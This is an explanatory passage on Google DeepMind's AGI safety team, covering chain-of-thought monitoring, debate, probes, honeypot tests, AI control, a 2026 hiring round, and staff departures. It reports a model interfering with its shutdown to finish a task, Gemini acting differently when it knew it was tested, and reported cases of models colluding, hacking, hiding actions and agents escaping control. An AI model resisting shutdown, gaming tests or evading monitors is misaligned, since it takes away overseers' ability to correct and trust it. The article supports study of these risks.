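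The team confirmed this argument in experiments. It also developed a measure of how many reasoning steps a model can carry out without writing anything, so researchers can check whether the argument still applies to new designs.

The argument shows only that the information must be there, not that people can understand it. For now, models tend to reason in ordinary language because they learned from human text. Shah told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that monitoring would probably keep working for about four or five years, which was longer than many people expected. Shah and Farquhar believe their work did a lot to change the field's opinion of chain of thought. They may be right, but several other organisations helped write the position paper that made the case, so it is hard to say how much of the change ASAT caused.

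In July 2026 the oversight team was spending most of its effort on debate experiments, none of which it had published. It may have met the goal privately.

The team did publish some new theory about dishonest debaters who break an easy problem into hard pieces. In a new version of debate, called prover-estimator debate, the honest opponent only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the false one. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is unreasonable, but can't because the argument is too complex for either side to follow.

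The team also studied people checking facts in AI answers. Evidence collected by an AI helped them a lot, but when they also saw the AI's reasoning and how confident it was, they could trust it too much and become less accurate.

**Safeguards based on internals.** By July 2026 Google was using probes in production to help prevent misuse. Shah had said that a safeguard could count as better just by being faster or cheaper. Probes usually are, since they are small and read activity the model has already computed. It is unclear from the summary whether the probes were ready by the end of 2025.

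That makes two clear successes and a probable third. Shah's forecast of four or five would be right if the team also produced the two safety cases.

### What had changed by July 2026

Shah and Farquhar wrote that they were now "fully in the midgame" and focused more on getting their work into production. In 2024 the team's interpretability work had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which it used to find understandable features inside a model. The team then tried them on various practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of that effort elsewhere. Gemma Scope 2, a later set of free tools for outside researchers, still includes them.

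Nanda's ambitions for interpretability had narrowed too. He told Wiblin in July 2025 that he no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. He had come to see interpretability as one useful safeguard among several. Simple probes had also done surprisingly well compared with more sophisticated techniques.

The team's study of a model that seemed to resist being shut down is a good example of the simpler approach. The model was solving maths problems and interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped it from finishing. Nanda worried that this might be real self-preservation. His colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the model's chain of thought and found that it was just trying to complete the task. The team then told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, and the resistance fell to zero. Nanda called it "slightly embarrassing"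 that nobody had needed the fancier interpretability techniques.

Probes were harder to put into production than such a simple method might seem, because they affect many parts of the software that runs Gemini. Shah and Farquhar credit the Frontier Safety Framework with prompting Google to start work on safeguards like these well before it needed them.

The new Deep Alignment area is an even clearer break with the past. ASAT used to avoid working on the current priorities for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. In 2024 a team member defended this policy, but only for models that were "still not that capable". By 2026 Shah and Farquhar thought current models were probably similar enough to the ones that would greatly speed up AI research that progress would carry over. The way companies train today's models might also affect how later ones turn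 out. And if Gemini soon began to drive AI research, it would be important that Gemini itself was aligned.

Deep Alignment therefore looks for projects that should also work on future systems and then works closely with the Gemini teams to put them into production. For example, it has studied which stages of training give Gemini its safety properties and whether training on artificial documents can instil good principles.

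This is slightly at odds with what Shah told 80,000 Hours in December 2025. He said that success in aligning current models was not much evidence about the problems that had originally worried him, such as supervising an AI system whose arguments humans struggle to follow. The two views are compatible if Deep Alignment is meant for the next few generations of models and amplified oversight for the superhuman models that follow.

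| Work area in July 2026 | In August 2024 | By July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent control and monitorability | Monitoring mentioned mainly as future work | A major area, including chain of thought and monitors for internal agents |
| Deep Alignment | Did not exist | Works with the Gemini teams on training |
| Interpretability | Mostly sparse autoencoders | Probes, investigations of suspicious behaviour, and research tools |
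| Amplified oversight | Debate theory and experiments without training | Still mostly debate |
| Alignment evaluations | Not a separate area | Tests of whether models will sabotage work |
| Frontier Safety | Much of the work done within ASAT | Spread across many teams at Google |
| Causal alignment | Using cause and effect to study agents' incentives | Continues, with more work on inferring agents' beliefs and goals from behaviour |

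The alignment evaluations include "honeypots", which give a model a chance to do harm in a situation taken from real use. The team hopes the realism will make the model less likely to suspect a test. Shah and Farquhar doubted that honeypots would catch a very competent schemer, but thought they might catch an early one. In other tests, Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it knew it was being tested, because it took the test to be one of strategic ability.

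### Why implementation became the bottleneck

Wiblin recorded the interview with Shah on 4 December 2025, and 80,000 Hours published it on 2 June 2026. Shah said that his team had plenty of ideas and knew what it needed to do, and that the hard part was getting it done.

The main reason is that Google has to produce a single set of model weights for Gemini that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, behaving safely, running fast and speaking many languages. A change that improves one of these can unexpectedly make another worse. For example, the team might add training examples that make Gemini safer, then have to remove them because they made it worse at something unrelated. Google has to check each change for such side effects, so it can make only a few safety improvements at a time.

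Filters outside the model are easier to change, but they can't solve every problem. A safeguard that works can still be impractical if it uses too much computing power or keeps users waiting. If it has to connect the model's internals to the software around the model, several teams will have to cooperate to build it. Shah advised outside researchers who want companies to use their work to try the simplest method first, and to measure these drawbacks as well as the benefit.

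AI control, which aims to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned, creates similar work. Shah expected Google DeepMind to rely on control in the medium term when arguing that Gemini is safe from misalignment. He thought building the infrastructure was much harder than the machine learning needed for the monitors.

This changed who the team wanted to hire. Shah said that over the previous year or two it had come to need more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", and fewer who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. That meant more software engineering relative to machine learning research. In February 2025 he had called the preference for engineers a correction to a minor imbalance, but by December it looked much more lasting.

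Shah still wanted conceptual ability, research taste and skill in machine learning. People who add a safeguard to Gemini also have to design a good test of whether it works, and avoid tuning the safeguard just to pass that test.

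## The July 2026 call, the selection process and the dispute over joining

In July 2026, alongside the summary of its recent work, ASAT opened another public round of hiring, with several jobs across all its research areas (Farquhar and Shah, 2026, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*). Farquhar and Shah were not looking for any one type of person. They thought of everyone as a "member of technical staff", a title Anthropic was already using in 2022, though some people would lean towards research and others towards engineering.

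The team planned to hire excellent people and then adapt to them. Farquhar and Shah admitted that they had less room to adapt than before, because the team had taken on more ongoing responsibilities as its work moved into production. They were also flexible about location, but thought most people would be most productive in San Francisco or London. The July 2026 post set no deadline, whereas the February 2025 post had given applicants eleven days.

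### Three qualities

The first quality on their list was mission alignment. Members of ASAT believe that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that they have a responsibility to do something about it, but they disagree a good deal about the details and the best plan.

Applicants do not have to think that disaster is likely. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the ordinary alignment techniques companies already use will probably prevent catastrophic misalignment. He agrees that training could easily teach a model to deceive people. But he expects companies to train models on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so a model would more naturally learn to cheat for a high score in that time than to pursue a much longer project like taking over the world. He knows of no argument that rules out short-term cheating growing into that kind of ambition. He thinks the possibility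 justifies a lot of work, but he doesn't expect it to happen by default.

Farquhar and Shah used "agency" to mean starting things without waiting for instructions, being comfortable with uncertainty and getting work done fast. They used "teamwork" to mean liking and respecting colleagues and putting the team's needs first. These qualities can conflict, since a self-starter may want to pursue something the team doesn't need. Farquhar and Shah did not rank them in the post.

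### Engineering with coding agents

Some of the jobs depend mainly on engineering and don't require an experienced researcher, but researchers must be fairly skilled engineers. The team now expects more engineering skill from its researchers than it did in 2022, when Shah could imagine hiring a scientist who did rather badly in the coding interview.

It also measures engineering skill differently. Farquhar and Shah mostly care how productive someone will be with strong coding agents. Candidates can use these agents without limit in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect that most who choose not to will fail.

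They don't describe the interview tasks. But if an agent writes most of the code, candidates presumably have to distinguish themselves by deciding what to build, dividing up the work and noticing the agent's mistakes. That would fit Nanda's description of senior engineering, which was largely about knowing when to investigate a problem in detail. Such tasks would also help a researcher who has good ideas but writes code slowly. Someone who is excellent at writing code by hand but has avoided agents would be at a serious disadvantage, and would benefit from practice with them before applying.

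### How ASAT sees itself

Farquhar and Shah listed four ways they thought ASAT differed from the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, as far as they could tell from outside.

- **It builds technical tools for governance.** A test that regulators rely on may have to work across companies, be easy to understand and be hard to game. ASAT produced the first suite of tests for dangerous capabilities, and a method for measuring AI progress over several years that the research group Epoch AI uses in its capability index. Such tools do not make up the majority of ASAT's work, and a lot of the rest is about designing safe AI systems. But Farquhar and Shah think most other technical safety researchers don't do this kind of work at all.
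- **It prefers knowledge to advocacy.** They think everyone wants AI to be safe, and that the difficulties are often disagreements about facts or problems of execution. So they see the team's job mainly as producing evidence and better techniques.
- **It concentrates on much more capable future systems.** This doesn't usually mean superintelligence. A more typical target is an AI system with roughly human "raw intelligence" that speeds up progress dramatically through other advantages, such as working faster.
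- **Its projects feed into one overall approach.** This is a major reason why the team writes long technical roadmaps, such as the 2025 plan for AGI safety and a later one for AI control.

Farquhar and Shah admitted that these preferences have drawbacks. They said that it would be bad if everybody in the field avoided advocacy, and that the focus on future systems had probably made ASAT late to useful work on present ones, such as research inspired by the persona selection model. This is the idea that a language model learns to imitate many characters and that later training picks out one of them. They published the list mainly to attract people who like ASAT's approach.

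The third difference is already shrinking. Deep Alignment works closely with the teams that train today's Gemini, and Farquhar and Shah expected ASAT to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice.

In the comments, a reader questioned the second difference. Farquhar and Shah had given the example of training that rewards or penalises a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, which might teach the model to hide its reasoning. ASAT studied when this is risky and when it isn't, instead of demonstrating that it can go wrong. The reader pointed out that experiments by OpenAI and Anthropic on such dangers had also produced new information, which could help settle disagreements about the facts. Google DeepMind had also contributed to the position paper on monitoring chains of thought, which the reader understood to be pure advocacy with no new experiments.

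In its reply, the team conceded that the line was blurred and that ASAT did not rule out advocacy. It said the preference mattered much more for internal decisions, such as how much time to spend networking and building influence to get a safeguard into production. The team borrowed the terms "king power" and "wizard power", which roughly mean being able to get other people to do things and being able to do them yourself. ASAT tends to seek wizard power. This preference is a better guide for applicants than the example in the post because it describes how they would spend their time. It is also slightly awkward for a team whose main problem is implementation, since getting a safeguard into Gemini depends heavily on persuading other teams.

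### What new recruits might work on

Farquhar and Shah expected control measures in particular to become essential to safety soon. ASAT's control research had mostly been about keeping chains of thought readable and monitoring them. The two thought the team had done much of the easy work, and they now planned to focus more on what to do when this monitoring no longer works, for example if a model reasons in internal numbers instead of words.

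The team would need other ways to investigate why a model behaved as it did, and interpretability methods that work on these new designs. It also wanted better defences and more realistic attacks to test them. It would keep investing in amplified oversight, because Farquhar and Shah know of no approach except alignment that might keep working as AI becomes very powerful.

One applicant for a British job asked how anyone would check the monitor. When a model writes out its reasoning, people can compare the monitor's verdict with the written record. Without that record, they may have no correct answer to compare it with while the system is in use. In the applicant's small experiments, changing the automated scorer had altered the results far more than changing the model under test. The applicant suggested testing the monitor on cases with known answers, as in forensic science. That would help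 in the laboratory, but it wouldn't show that the monitor works on kinds of deception nobody thought to include.

### From application to offer

Hiring in this round had five steps:

1. Applicants submit a CV through a British or American form. Farquhar and Shah strongly encourage them to add a note with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and one on why they want to work with the team.
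2. The team reads the CVs and notes and decides whom to interview.
3. Those who pass have a short screening interview about a few things that matter to the team. Lots of practice is not supposed to help, and there are no short programming puzzles of the kind found on the website LeetCode.
4. A fairly small number of candidates have about four remote interviews on a range of topics.
5. A very small number go on to interviews that match them with a particular team.

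All this usually takes at least a couple of months, though the team was trying to make it faster.

The note is applicants' best chance to explain what a CV can't. Farquhar and Shah find mission alignment especially hard to judge from a list of jobs, so anyone who hasn't worked on extreme risks from AI needs to say why they want to start. The 2022 application form asked about candidates' interest in alignment for much the same reason. Farquhar and Shah wanted simple, blunt language and were happy with bullet points. They warned that a real person would read the note, one "who is made sad by jargon and empty phrases". The CV should highlight whatever is directly relevant to the job.

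The formal requirements seem to have been stricter than the post, which mentions no minimum experience. A recent graduate who had applied for the London job wrote in the comments that the application had changed to "not proceeding" extremely quickly. The graduate had five years of programming experience, none of it professional, and asked whether the team strictly applied the three years of software development listed in the qualifications. One quick rejection doesn't show that the team screens people out on years of experience alone, but applicants should read the formal qualifications as well as the post, and use the note to explain any gap.

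### The case for joining

In the post, Farquhar and Shah also give reasons to want the job, including access to Google's models and computing power and significant support from leadership. Google is interested in acting responsibly and then setting norms and policy, and they think ASAT's research makes those norms stricter than they would otherwise be. They also think Google's reputation for seriousness gives its actions more influence on policy than similar actions by other AI companies would have.

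Their most important argument is that much of ASAT's work might never have happened without the team, though this is the judgement of two people who are trying to hire. If they are right, a new member adds something to the field and doesn't just move work from one organisation to another.

Shah does not ask anyone to rely on company promises. He told 80,000 Hours that companies can usually get out of a public commitment if they want to, giving the example of Anthropic, which had softened the strong wording in the first version of its safety policy. He approved of the change because the best course of action shifts as research advances. Two or three years earlier, for instance, people had wanted to add alignment research to a model's training data so that it could help with that research. The usual view now is that companies should filter it out, because a model might learn to imitate a malicious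 AI or find out how its overseers plan to catch it.

Shah trusts Google's statements more than those of Anthropic or OpenAI because Google is more cautious about what it says. For people who do not trust the companies, he recommends independent evaluators who have good access and spend a lot of time on the details. If he had to change careers, one of his top two choices would be work like that of AI Lab Watch, an independent safety scorecard for AI companies.

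### A researcher who stopped believing in the seat at the table

Joining a company to influence it requires trusting the people who run it. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) explains how Alex Turner, a research scientist there, lost that trust. Turner spent months trying to stop Google from signing a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and an oversight system, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but Google signed the deal without adopting the proposal.

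Hassabis had argued that working closely with Google let him help decide safety questions when they came up. Turner replied that employees had won no binding provisions in what may have been the clearest ethical test Gemini would ever face, and asked when they ever would.

Turner also argued that any credible case for Gemini's safety would probably depend heavily on monitoring its chain of thought. But Turner expected the military to run Gemini in an isolated data centre, where by default nobody with the right training would check its reasoning for deception. If so, Google could still supply Gemini to a dangerous setting where nobody used ASAT's monitor, however good it was. Turner was partly guessing about the technical arrangements, which are secret.

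Turner's account is good evidence that concerned staff had little influence over this contract. It is weaker evidence about their influence on Gemini's ordinary safeguards, where ASAT has gotten probes and monitors into use. Turner also says that Google withdrew from another military competition after an internal ethics review, although the company officially cited a lack of resources.

Song (2026), writing for the Korean news site Wikitree, reported in August that Hassabis and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, were stepping down in the largest reorganisation of AI work in the company's history. Google is also moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which describes worries that the team will lose access and independence. Before the August changes, Farquhar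 and Shah wrote about their support from leadership, so candidates may want to ask in an interview whether they still have it.

### The departures of Engels and Chughtai

Two members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety staff explained in mid-September 2026 why they had left. One was Josh Engels, whom Nanda had persuaded to leave a PhD early. According to MATS's page *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, he had been working on the science of post-training (the later stages of a model's training) and on stress-testing models' alignment. Stress testing was one of the newer areas ASAT was hiring for that summer. The other was Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer. He left in July, the same month as the hiring post, Reuters (2026) reported in *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

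According to *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Engels had enjoyed his work at Google DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He had left about three weeks earlier for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, because he thought the stakes were so high. This account is fuller than headlines such as Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026), which made his departure sound like a protest against his employer.

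Engels was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build smarter successors, which then do the same. He thought a safe version could bring enormous benefits but that nobody yet knew how to make AI reliable enough for it. He cited recent reports of models colluding, hacking into companies, hiding what they had done and manipulating people. None of these incidents was especially dangerous in itself, but he took them as evidence that current models are not aligned enough to improve themselves safely. At METR he planned to study how misalignment arises in training, whether existing safeguards are good enough and whether the industry is on course to solve alignment.

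Shah had been less alarmed by earlier examples of bad behaviour. In December 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that most cases of scheming he had looked into did not resemble a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal of its own, and that some looked more like a model playing an evil AI from science fiction. He said this before the incidents of summer 2026, so the two men were judging different evidence. They also had different questions in mind, since a model can be too unreliable to put in charge of building its successor even if it has no plan to take over the world.

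Chughtai wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that time to prevent this might be running out. Kanchwala reports that Chughtai thought AI's abilities were improving faster than people's understanding of how to align it. One of his examples was that OpenAI's agents had reportedly escaped the company's control and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wanted companies to slow their race, be more open and coordinate on a pace that society can safely absorb. In his next job, he would help more people work effectively on catastrophic risks from AI.

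Much of what Chughtai wanted is outside ASAT's power. Its engineers can make Gemini safer, but they can't control OpenAI's agents or get rival companies to slow down together. Someone who thinks competition is the main danger may therefore be frustrated working on a team that prefers knowledge to advocacy, however good its research is.

### Bengio's appeal

On 8 October 2026 the argument for leaving gained a much more prominent supporter in Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had ignored warnings about AI for years because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved.

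Bengio said he was not judging people who stay, and accepted that they have far more information and resources than the public. He objected that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's similar argument about its rivals. He thought that none of them was prepared to build it safely, and that governments were not on course to regulate it in time.

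Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, but that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and people.

Bengio judges a safety team by whether it slows the race, which ASAT does not claim to do, while Farquhar and Shah ask whether its work makes AI systems safer and whether anyone else would have done it. For someone deciding whether to join, a lot depends on what would happen if they didn't. If Google would train the same model with weaker safeguards, staying away makes things worse. Bengio's case is much stronger if the presence of respected safety researchers makes it easier for Google to keep racing, or if they could do equally good work elsewhere.

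The answer also depends on the kind of work. Building monitors into Gemini requires a job at Google, but someone Google doesn't employ may be better placed to check whether those monitors are good enough. Engels's move to METR is the kind of step Bengio asked for, and it puts him in independent evaluation, which Shah recommends to people who don't trust the companies.
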